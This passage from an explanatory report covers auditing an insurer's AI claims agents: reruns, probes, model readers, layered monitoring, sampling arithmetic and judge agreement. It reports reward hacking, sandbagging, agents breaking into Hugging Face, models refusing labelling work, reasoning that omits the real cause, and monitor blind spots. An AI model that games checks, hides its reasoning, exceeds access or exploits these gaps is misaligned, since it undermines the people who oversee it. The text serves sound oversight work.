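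The cause of Astra's decline is disputed. OpenAI attributes it to greater intelligence, and says neither direct pressure on the reasoning nor the architecture was responsible. The commentary argues that the drop is too large to fit the trend, that Astra does use some recurrent depth, and that its training data may now include many descriptions of monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, though it may have seen some of the problems in training. The outside evidence can't settle the dispute. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues found, based on two training runs, that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but those reassuring results clearly don't carry over to newer models.

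OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. If a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning is still visible. But most claims decisions are easy for a current model, which can compare two dates without writing anything. An insurer therefore can't assume that its agents' written reasoning will include the step that determined a decision, even when no agent is concealing anything. OpenAI concludes that auditing techniques have to go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

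### Rerunning a session with one factor changed

An investigator who doubts that "I'll open the first" explains the agent's choice can test it. The insurer restores the kitchen claim from its record and runs the agent many times in each of two arms. The search returns the old wording first in the original arm, as it did in March, and the current wording first in the changed arm. Everything else stays the same. The tools return saved results so that no real letters go out.

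Let p₁ be the share of refusals in the original arm, p₀ the share in the changed arm, and n the number of runs in each. The estimated effect of the order is p₁ − p₀, and its standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The results below are invented.

| Runs per arm | Refusals, old wording first | Refusals, current wording first | Difference | 95% interval |
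|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 (23%) | 2 (7%) | 17 points | −1 to 34 points |
| 200 | 48 (24%) | 12 (6%) | 18 points | 11 to 25 points |

With 30 runs per arm, the results are consistent with the order having no effect, but with 200 they show a clear one. The larger experiment should use fresh runs, especially if the investigator first tried several factors and kept the most promising. When a change has no real effect, about half of the estimates still come out above zero by chance, so keeping only the large ones exaggerates the effect. Guan and colleagues had this problem in their own tests, which also used 30 runs per arm, and an apparent fall in monitorability during one model's training turned out to be noise of this sort. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether to keep a case and the other 40% to measure the effect.

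The rates also put a lower limit on how many refusals depended on the order:

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = (0.24 − 0.06)/0.24 = 75%.

Allowing for chance, the limit could be anywhere from about 54% to 86%. The investigator can now check the written reasoning against this limit. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning from the 48 refusals in the original arm and finds the order given as a reason in 9 (19%). At least three-quarters of the refusals depended on the order, so the reasoning usually omits the cause, and the insurer shouldn't rely on it to explain similar refusals. If the monitor found the order in 40 of the 48, the reasoning would pass this check, but the investigator would also want to know how often the monitor finds the order given as a reason in runs that ended in payment.

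None of this proves what caused the refusal in March. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines a change as the cause of an outcome if the outcome occurs with the change and would not have occurred without it. Nobody can run the same March session with and without the change, so the investigator can say only that the refusal probably depended on the order. Even that conclusion assumes the provider hasn't changed the model since March.

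The definition also leaves out influences that don't change the outcome. For example, the agent might choose the old wording if either it came first or the customer joined in 2025. When both are true, reversing the order would make little difference, even though the order may well have influenced the agent. The investigator would have to change both facts together to find out, and won't detect any factor they don't think to vary.

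Running a two-call session 400 times takes little compute, but running a 40-call session 400 times takes as much as processing 400 ordinary long claims, so the insurer would keep the method for disputes and recurring faults. In the kitchen claim, the result supports changing the search so that it returns only the policy wording in force. The 12 refusals that occurred when the current wording appeared first need separate review, because an agent that refuses claims to close them sooner would also produce some refusals in that condition.

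## How can a million sessions be reviewed?

Rerunning a session can show what a refusal depended on, but someone first has to pick that session out of a million. If a claims handler needs ten minutes to read one, reading them all would take about 167,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for roughly 1,100 people at 150 hours each. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and the insurer has to decide which software reads what and how much of its output people can check.

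### Kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | What it reads | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fields in the session record | Almost nothing per session | Faults nobody wrote a rule for |
| Activation probe | Numbers inside the model as it runs | Very little, for whoever runs the model | Faults unlike its training examples |
| Model-based reader | The text of the session | A fee for every token | Facts that are not in the record |
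| Investigative agent | The text, and anything its tools can reach | Many model calls per session | Leads it does not follow up |
| Person | Whatever is on the screen | Minutes of paid time | Details in long or repetitive sessions |

A fixed rule would have caught the expired wording in the kitchen claim, but the insurer can't use one to judge "reasonable care". That requires a reviewer that can handle free text.

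A model-based reader is a second language model that receives the session and a question about it, such as "Does the refusal rely on a clause that the agent had reason to doubt?" Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several on agent logs that human reviewers had already labelled for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best readers caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have worked, but it is worth checking that a model will do the labelling before building a review system around it.

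An investigative agent is a reader that can use tools. If the record of the kitchen claim listed only the document the audited agent opened, a reader without tools would probably see nothing wrong. An investigative agent could search the policy database and find the wording in force on 12 March.

METR used agents of this kind after a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and another 1.2 million file fragments. Hall and Thompson report that the analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model use. That is about $300 per transcript, ignoring the fragments. METR warned that its analysis agents might have made errors it had not caught. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models doing the analysis, also tended to accept an agent's own view of events without questioning it. A reviewer with that habit would accept an agent's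 claim that the policy excludes leaks from appliances.

### How a probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If hₜ is the list for token t, the score is

sₜ = w · hₜ + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b so that faulty examples score high and sound ones low. The model has to compute hₜ anyway, so the probe adds only this small sum.

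A probe scores each token in a session, and how it combines thousands of scores into one verdict matters a great deal. Suppose 50 tokens in a 50,000-token session score 10 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.01, too low for any useful threshold to flag. Taking the highest score avoids this, but in a long session some harmless token will probably score high too.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems when they trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The table gives their results on very long prompts, where a request might appear among whole repositories of code.

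| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest token scores | 0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average of any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probe in the last row costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a model-based reader. On short prompts it missed 8.6% of attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a reader. In conversations where the intent emerged over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. Probes may have the same weakness when used to review agents, whose faults often show only across several steps. Google has since put probes into production for Gemini. The study covers only what users send, so it does not show how well a probe judges what a model writes or does.

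In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that carries a memory from one token to the next. It runs on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI, and monitors both the user's requests and the agent's actions. They divided agent sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and a model-based reader detected 72.7%.

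The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a language model wrote the labels and left a chunk unlabelled when its own answers conflicted. The scores therefore leave out many of the doubtful cases, and most disputes over "reasonable care" involve doubtful cases.

It is also unclear what a probe would find in the kitchen claim. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal inside open-weight models that accompanies cheating and is linked to concepts such as gaming a metric. Probes built on such signals caught cases that readers of the written reasoning had missed. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells tools for examining models' internals, but the finding is plausible, since a model that cheats has usually identified a shortcut. An agent that overlooks a date has not. A probe might therefore catch an agent that refuses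 claims to close them sooner, but miss one that applies the 2025 wording by mistake.

### From alerts to working hours

Suppose the insurer's monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 1,000 faulty sessions in a month it flags 900. Of the 999,000 sound ones it flags 9,990. If π is the prevalence, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F) = 900 / 10,890 ≈ 8%.

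Eleven of every twelve flags in the queue are false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the queue takes 1,815 hours a month, the work of about 12 people, and they are unlikely to still be reading carefully by the end of the week.

The same monitor would look very precise in a laboratory test. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open-weight models at three sets of test tasks. If half the sessions are faulty, these two error rates give a precision of 99%.

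A second stage can remove most of the false alarms before a person sees them. Suppose a stronger model checks only the flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sessions in the queue | 900 | 810 |
| Sound sessions in the queue | 9,990 | About 500 |
| Precision | 8% | 62% |
| Share of all faults detected | 90% | 81% |
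| Human review per month | 1,815 hours | 218 hours |

The second stage saves about 1,600 hours and misses 90 faults that the first stage had found. Most insurers would accept that trade-off. But the 5% rate is hard to achieve, because the sound sessions that reach the second stage already looked suspicious to the first, and two similar models may make the same mistakes. The insurer has to measure the rate on those sessions, not on ordinary traffic.

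Published results often use a false positive rate of 5%, which would be far too high for a first stage if people had to review every flag. A monitor that caught 80% of the faults at that rate would send the handlers 800 faulty sessions and 49,950 sound ones, which would take nearly 8,500 hours to read. Hall and Thompson similarly conclude from their tests that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet suitable where someone has to catch nearly every case.

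Improving the agents lowers precision, the share of flagged sessions that are faulty. If the insurer repairs its policy search and faults fall to 1 in 10,000 sessions, the single-stage queue shrinks only from 10,890 sessions to 10,089, and just 90 of them are faulty. The handlers have almost as much to read but find a tenth as many faulty sessions. At that point the insurer should raise the threshold or add a stage, or the handlers will gradually come to treat the review as a formality.

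### The price of reading

If every session produces 50,000 tokens, as in the 40-call example, reading each session once means processing 50 billion tokens a month. Each dollar charged per million tokens adds $50,000 to the monthly bill. The prices below are round examples, since actual prices vary by model and change often.

| Price per million tokens | All 1,000,000 sessions | Only the 10,890 flagged sessions |
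|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $5,000 | $54 |
| $1 | $50,000 | $545 |
| $5 | $250,000 | $2,723 |

Using a cheap model to read everything and an expensive one to read only what it flags costs about $7,700, against $250,000 for using the expensive model throughout. These figures cover input only. A model that reasons at length before each verdict also adds output costs, which are usually higher per token. At $50 an hour, handlers' time costs about $91,000 if the cheap model screens alone and about $11,000 if the expensive model checks its flags. Adding this second check therefore saves roughly $80,000 a month in handlers' time for less than $3,000 in input costs.

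The insurer can recover some of the lost detection by changing which sessions it sends to the second stage. In the arrangement above, that stage sees only flagged sessions, so it can reject flags but can't find faults the first stage missed. Kramár and colleagues instead used two thresholds. Their system passes a session when the probe's score p ≤ τ₁, flags it when p ≥ τ₂, and lets a model-based reader decide when p falls in between. The reader therefore also checks sessions that the probe would narrowly have passed. One such combination did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide and many of the differences between combinations may be noise.

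They also gave false alarms on ordinary, unrelated prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks when choosing thresholds, because nearly all of Gemini's traffic is harmless. The insurer would have to set such a weight too. Ten minutes of a handler's time costs about $8, while wrongly refusing a kitchen claim may cost the customer thousands. This suggests that the insurer should accept a fairly large number of false alarms for each fault caught. The number of handlers is more likely to limit how many it can accept than the value of their time.

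If the middle band contained 5% of the insurer's sessions, the stronger reader would process 2.5 billion tokens a month, which would cost $12,500 at the highest price in the table.

### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, gives the fullest public description of a layered system. The system monitors the company's own use of its models to let staff step in before an incident gets worse. Its layers are activation probes (layer 0), a model-based reviewer (layer 1), an investigative agent (layer 2) and an automated investigation (layer 3). People decide on the response.

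An insurer that built a similar system could also send on a random share of the sessions that raised no flag, which would give the later layers a chance to find what the first one missed. Its first stage leaves 989,110 sessions unflagged, 100 of them faulty. A random 5% of these is about 49,500 sessions and would contain about 5 of those faults. That is a poor way to catch faults, since the next reader has to go through almost 10,000 sessions for each one. But if all five turned out to be refusals under a renewed policy, the insurer would know what its first stage cannot see. (The same sample can also serve to estimate the total number of faults.)

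Each added layer can also drop a true flag. If four layers each pass on 90% of the faulty sessions they receive, only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, reach a person. A high detection rate for one layer is therefore weak evidence of how well the whole system works, and tests of such a system should follow known faults all the way to the human queue.

OpenAI checks its monitoring system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat it. Recorded incidents are realistic, but somebody had to notice each one, so they over-represent behaviour that is easy to notice. Simulated attacks can cover behaviour that nobody has seen yet, but they are only as informative as they are realistic. Auditing current traffic avoids both problems but requires reading a great many uneventful sessions. OpenAI had also reported earlier that its monitor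 flagged every session that employees had flagged independently, which is reassuring only if employees notice more than the obvious cases.

A monitor can also miss sessions because it never receives them. If 8 of the insurer's 40 applications, handling a fifth of the sessions, never send their records to the monitor, a 90% true positive rate falls to 72% across the company. The monitor's dashboard would not show this, because the missing sessions would not appear on it. As with missing log entries, comparing the monitor's records with the provider's bill would reveal the gap.

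### During the session or afterwards

A reviewer that works during the session can stop an output before it is delivered. Probes suit this well because they produce a score with every token. Alfano and colleagues measured only a 0.6% loss in throughput when 64 people used the model at once, with the probe running on one extra processor. A model-based reader takes longer, but it can inspect a finished output before the system delivers it or carries out a tool call.

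The washing machine session took 9.5 seconds. A reader that added another 20 seconds would be too slow for a live chat but wouldn't matter for a letter. The insurer can also get most of the benefit of rereading a session after every step by reading it once, immediately before the agent sends a letter or makes a payment, at a twentieth of the price. Rereading a 40-call session after every step means processing 1,025,000 tokens instead of 50,000, the same growth that made full logs so large. At $1 per million tokens, the monthly bill would rise from $50,000 to just over $1 million, before any discount the provider gives for repeated text.

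False alarms do more harm when a flag stops the session, though. If every flag from the first stage held up a letter until a handler had read it, 9,990 customers a month would wait for no reason, some of them stranded abroad with a travel claim. The insurer can stop a session only when it triggers a fixed rule or its flag survives the second stage, and let the other sessions finish. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* makes a similar distinction between safeguards that block and monitoring that observes.

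Review after the session can be slower and more thorough, and it can use information that nobody had at the time, such as a complaint, a handler's reversal, or forty other sessions with the same odd step. If someone catches a mistaken refusal the next morning, it does little harm, since the insurer can write again and apologise. Payments are harder to get back, so it is more important to review them before the money leaves.

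Verdicts from slow review can also be used to improve faster review. At Reflection AI, a language model labelled the probe's training data by working through a chart of policy questions for each chunk, with several calls and more specific questions where the answer was unclear. This would be much too slow during a session, but the probe trained on those labels needs a tiny fraction of the computation. The insurer could similarly use its handlers' verdicts to train a small text classifier, or just to improve the first reader's instructions. However, a few hundred verdicts a month is not much data, and almost all of them would come from sessions that a monitor had already flagged.

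### Faults that nobody has listed

Rules, probes and readers all look for something that a person has described or labelled. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from users' reactions to find faults that nobody had thought of. In this method, which OpenAI published in January, AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, using only conversations from people whose settings allow this. A judge then works out whether ChatGPT did something that might explain the change, and quotes the evidence. Models then group the diagnoses into themes.

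Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted entire rows without asking or making a backup. A reviewer couldn't have been sure from the code alone that this was wrong, but the user's dismay made it clear. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer instead of getting on with the task, and the repetition made an otherwise harmless offer maddening.

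The signal can also be right by accident. One judge flagged a conversation because the user seemed distressed, but the distress was in a message the user wanted rewritten. That message asked someone for money and looked like a possible scam, and Sheahan calls the find "a fortunate catch".

More capable judges did better. GPT-5 beat the older o3, which beat the still older o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity from 0 to 7. Sheahan scored detection by F1 on a test set with a higher share of problem conversations than normal traffic, so the results rank the judges but don't show how many of their flags would be correct in ordinary use.

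Reading the sessions that lead to an unhappy reply gives only a modest advantage when faults are rare. Suppose 10% of the insurer's sessions lead to such a reply, and these are twice as likely as the others to contain a fault. The 100,000 unhappy sessions then contain about 182 of the 1,000 faults. A reader finds about one fault in every 550 of these sessions, compared with one in 1,000 when reading at random. The real advantage may be smaller, because people dislike having a claim refused even when the refusal is correct.

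The method is better at finding new kinds of fault than at finding every case of a fault. If thirty of the unhappy replies mention a recently renewed policy, a handler can read a few of those sessions, discover the problem with expired wordings, and have an engineer write a rule to detect it. The engineer can then run the rule on all million sessions, including those of customers who never complained, at almost no cost.

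### What a deployer can build

OpenAI and Google can put probes on their models because they run them. OpenAI can also give its reviewers the raw written reasoning. The insurer rents its model and has access to neither, so it can't use the layer of OpenAI's system that costs least to run. It could host an open-weight model and train its own probe. Alfano and colleagues built theirs into vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many companies use to run such models. But they trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, and the insurer has far fewer examples of bad claims reasoning. Otherwise it would have to ask its provider to run a probe for it.

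The insurer knows which policy wording applied on which day, what the plumber charged, and whether a handler later reversed the decision. Fixed rules can therefore take over much of the first layer's work, at least for faults in dates, amounts and permissions, and a cheap reader can cover the disputes that depend on judgement.

The investigative agent is affordable once the earlier stages have reduced the month's sessions to roughly 1,310. If it uses 500,000 tokens on each, ten times the length of the session, it would cost about $3,300 a month at $5 per million tokens. For the kitchen claim, it could put the two wordings side by side, mark the date of the leak, and attach the line where the agent under review chose the older document. If this cut a handler's work from ten minutes per session to three, the monthly total would fall from 218 hours to about 65. The handler should still be able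 to open the whole session with one click, and should sometimes do so even when the summary looks convincing, because the investigative agent may have left out the document that mattered.

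## Can an audit measure how often reasoning goes wrong across a company?

The review system gives the insurer a queue of bad decisions to correct, but the board will also want to know how many of the month's million sessions contained a serious reasoning fault, including those no monitor flagged. An audit can answer that reliably if two competent auditors working separately from the same records and criteria reach the same conclusion, and if the uncertainty they state is correct. If a hundred auditors each drew a sample and gave a 95% range for the fault rate, about 95 of the ranges should contain the true rate.

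An audit can meet one condition and fail the other. If two auditors rely on the same poor monitor, they will agree and both be wrong. Careful auditors with small samples may both report ranges that honestly reflect their uncertainty, yet disagree about whether the fault rate is acceptable.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of the month's sessions at random, has people read them all, and finds no serious fault. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of drawing n sound sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest rate at which such a lucky draw would still happen 5% of the time:

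(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3,000 the limit is 0.1%, which happens to be the insurer's actual rate. Reading for 500 hours without finding a fault is therefore consistent with 1,000 faults a month.

The rule assumes that readers notice every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever zero events are reported. If the insurer's readers notice only 80% of faults, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%. The sample also has to cover the whole month, since 3,000 sessions from one uneventful day would include none from the night an update failed.

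One fault in a sample of n sessions raises the 95% upper limit on the fault rate to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Even modest claims therefore require large samples. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 sessions were faulty, an auditor needs a sample of 1,500 with no faults. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size has only a 22% chance of containing no faults, so most auditors would fail to establish the claim even though it is true. At the same true rate, a sample of about 9,700, in which the auditor can accept up to 12 faults, would establish it about 82% of the time. The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance, because continuing to sample until the results look good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

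### What the monitor missed

The same arithmetic limits what the insurer can learn about its monitor. In the single-stage example, the monitor flagged 10,890 sessions, 900 of them faulty, and left 989,110 unflagged. An auditor who doesn't know that 100 faults remain among these reads 5,000 of them and finds none, which is the likeliest result. The limit is then 3/5,000, or 0.06%, and 0.06% of 989,110 is about 590. The auditor can say only that the monitor caught at least

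900 / (900 + 590) ≈ 60%

of the faults, although it really caught 90%. Reading 20,000 unflagged sessions would take over 3,300 hours and probably turn up two faults. The auditor could then claim a detection rate of at least 74%.

Sampling more heavily where faults seem likely is the right way to pursue a suspicion, but it weakens the limit an audit can put on faults that nobody suspects. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged sessions are refusals soon after a policy renewal and contain 60 of the 100 missed faults. An auditor who reads 2,500 of these will find seven or eight faults, each representing about eight in the group, and the insurer will learn about a serious problem. But if those readings come out of the original 5,000, only 2,500 are left for the other 969,110 sessions. Finding no faults in that smaller sample would still allow up to about 1,160 missed faults among those sessions, twice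 the earlier limit.

The insurer could also plant known faults. If it adds 300 faulty sessions to the monitor's input and the monitor flags 270, the detection rate for planted faults is 90%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. This takes little effort and gives a precise estimate, but planted faults, like simulated attacks, have to be realistic.

### Correcting the monitor's count

An auditor might try to avoid most of this reading by starting from the share of sessions the monitor flagged, 1.089%. In medicine, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave an adjustment now named after Rogan and Gladen.

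Let q be the share of sessions the monitor flags and p the share that are really faulty. Se, the sensitivity, is the true positive rate, and Sp, the specificity, is 1 minus the false positive rate. Flags come from faulty sessions that the monitor catches and from sound sessions that it flags by mistake:

q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

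For the insurer, with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.99, this is 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1%. But the auditor has to estimate the specificity, and small errors in that estimate change the result a lot.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated fault rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.2% | 0.32% |

An error of 0.2 percentage points more than triples the estimate. The sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

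The correction sometimes produces negative rates, which are impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to the rate at which models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. That is reasonable in a research paper, but an insurer's auditor who did the same could report that a million sessions contained no faults.

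Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction to model judges and worked out how uncertain the result is. If people have labelled m₀ sound sessions and m₁ faulty ones to measure the monitor's errors, and the monitor has read so many sessions that chance in q is negligible, the variance of the estimate is roughly

[(1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

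At the insurer's fault rate, p² is one millionth, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, and people should spend most of their labelling time on sound sessions. Even with 10,000 labelled sound sessions, the estimated fault rate is 0.10%, give or take 0.22 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to 0.05 points would take about 190,000 sound sessions.

The correction works much better for common events. In an example from Lee and colleagues where the judge passes 30% of answers, about 200 human labels are enough for a range less than ten percentage points wide. For rare faults, the insurer would do better to ignore the monitor and have people read 10,000 random sessions. That sample would contain about 10 faults and give a range of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%.

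Using the monitor only to sort sessions would work better still. Handlers read 1,000 of the flagged sessions and find about 83 faulty, which suggests that the monitor caught between 710 and 1,090 faults. They also read 5,000 unflagged sessions and find no faults, which allows for up to 590 more. Together, these results put the fault rate between about 0.07% and 0.17%, and the reading takes 1,000 hours. If handlers instead read 6,000 sessions drawn at random from the whole set, they would probably find six faults, giving a range of 0.04% to 0.22%. The split sample also needs no estimate of the monitor's specificity, because people check the flagged sessions themselves.

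### Do human reviewers agree?

All these calculations treat a human verdict as the truth, an assumption Lee and colleagues acknowledge making too. Whether it is fair depends heavily on what people have to decide.

In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two reviewers labelled 216 agent sessions as safe, unsafe or failed, using safety criteria written for each case, and disagreed on six. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of reviewers judged whether an agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries throughout a session, and disagreed on 32 of 160. Reviewers in *AgentBoundary* (2026), using scales from 0 to 3, gave exactly the same score 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for its helpfulness. Checking for an expired policy wording resembles the judgments on which reviewers mostly agreed, while judging "reasonable care" is probably closer to scoring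 helpfulness.

Some disagreements have no right answer. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three people label each item and then dropped eight samples, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. An auditor can't discard such cases the way a benchmark can, because the customer has already received the letter. The insurer therefore needs a written rule for them, such as counting a session as faulty only if two of three handlers would reject the decision.

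High agreement is also easy to achieve when faults are rare. Imagine that two auditors read the same 3,000 sessions and each marks three as faulty, but they pick different ones. They agree on 2,994 sessions, or 99.8%, and both report a fault rate of 0.1%. Yet they don't agree on a single fault. Cohen's kappa is a better measure:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

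Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 here. But a few slips can change it a lot. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), one reviewer's kappa on 60 sessions rose from 0.791 to 0.921 after the researchers corrected three verdicts for which the reviewer had pressed the wrong key.

Such mistakes would matter more to the insurer than to a laboratory. If readers wrongly mark 1 sound session in 500 as faulty, they will report about six false faults along with three real ones in a sample of 3,000, which is three times the true rate. A second person should therefore check every session that the first marks as faulty, which adds very little reading. To catch faults the first reader missed, someone would have to reread all the sessions, or at least a random sample of them.

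### Model judges and the mistakes they share

If models did the reading, sample size would no longer be limited. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could judge whether an agent operating a phone had completed its task. Human reviewers, who agreed with each other 88.4% of the time, had labelled 931 sessions. The model judges were right 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the method. Elaborate methods did no better overall than showing the model the instruction, the actions and a sample of screenshots.

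The judges also tended to make different kinds of errors. Wang and colleagues examined the sessions that at least four of five methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of 48 such errors were successes marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures marked as successes. An insurer that switched from GPT-5-mini to Qwen would see its measured fault rate drop without any change in its agents.

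Those are small or older models, but newer ones also differ. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested judges on finding the step where an agent went wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "no mistake" for more than a third of 30 failed sessions and flagged none of the 10 successful sessions included with them. The GPT-6 judges made the opposite error, flagging successful sessions as failures.

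A judge can give a badly wrong fault rate even if it has no overall bias toward leniency or strictness. The judge in *iOSWorld* (2026) disagreed with people on 148 criteria. It was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so its errors nearly cancelled. They wouldn't cancel at the insurer, where sound sessions far outnumber faulty ones. A judge that got 5% of each wrong would miss 50 of the 1,000 faulty sessions and wrongly flag 49,950 of the 999,000 sound ones.

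The usual remedy is a panel of different models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people for each item. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all three datasets. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the 51 may be cases where the "right" answer is itself doubtful, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

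Better models may not fix this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Suppose the insurer runs two monitors on every session, so that a fault escapes only if both miss it. Each misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%, or 10 of the 1,000 faults. If the misses have a correlation of φ, the share is

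0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9,

which at Kohli's value of 0.391 is 4.5%, or 45 faults. The insurer's monitors might be more or less alike than Kohli's judges, but a correlation of zero is very unlikely.

Shared mistakes can also lead an auditor to underestimate how many faults the monitors missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times, and an auditor could treat the two monitors as two catches. In this example, each monitor finds 900 faults and 845 appear on both lists, so together they find 955. The ecologists' formula gives 900 × 900/845, or about 959 faults in all, so the auditor would conclude that the monitors missed only 4 faults when they actually missed 45. People have to read some of the sessions that every monitor passed, because that is the only way to find the mistakes the monitors share.

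The insurer's agents may share blind spots. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others and found that this inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Wang and colleagues found that judges were not systematically lenient towards models from their own family, and the Qwen judge was harsher on other Qwen models. The difference may come from the task. A model that uses its own answer as the key will pass any model that makes the same mistakes, while a judge of phone sessions can check what happened on the screen. A monitor for claims needs the same kind of evidence.

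### Sessions that never reach the sample

An auditor can sample only from a list, and the insurer's list may be incomplete. A claims team might have connected a model to its mailbox through an employee's own account. This agent wouldn't appear on the insurer's bill from its provider, because the insurer doesn't pay for it. If the agent handles 20,000 sessions a month with untested instructions and a fault rate of 5%, it adds 1,000 faults and doubles the company's total, but no sample from the official list will contain any of them. One way to find such agents is to check that every letter and payment that left the company belongs to a registered session or a named employee. AI companies have this problem too. In October 2026, the evaluator METR reported that outside testers had found part of one laboratory's activity unmonitored.

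Some sessions on the list may also have no usable record. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report no burglary with one where only 10% have reported at all. Both have a count of zero, but only the first gives good grounds for thinking burglary is rare. Replacing a session that has no log with another could make faults look rarer than they are, because logging may fail most often in long or interrupted sessions, where reasoning faults could also be most common. It is safer to count the missing sessions as faulty when calculating the upper limit on the fault rate. If 15 of 3,000 sessions (0.5%) have no record and the rest are sound, that limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.77%.

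### Forty applications and a changing model

A sample of 3,000 sessions spread over 40 applications contains about 75 from each on average. If none of an application's 75 sessions is faulty, its fault rate could still be as high as 4%, so the audit can estimate the rate for the company but can barely do so for a single application such as travel claims. The company figure can also hide a bad application. A small one with 2,500 sessions a month, a tenth of them faulty, would account for a quarter of the insurer's faults, but the sample would contain only seven or eight of its sessions and quite possibly no fault. An auditor who instead makes 40 separate statements, one per application, each with 95% confidence, should expect up to two of the statements to be wrong.

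Teams also need to use the same criteria for every application. If the motor team counts a failure to check the customer's cover as a serious fault only when the payment was wrong, while the household team always counts it as one, their rates don't measure the same thing. The auditor can test for this by having both teams label the same 200 sessions, chosen to include many borderline cases.

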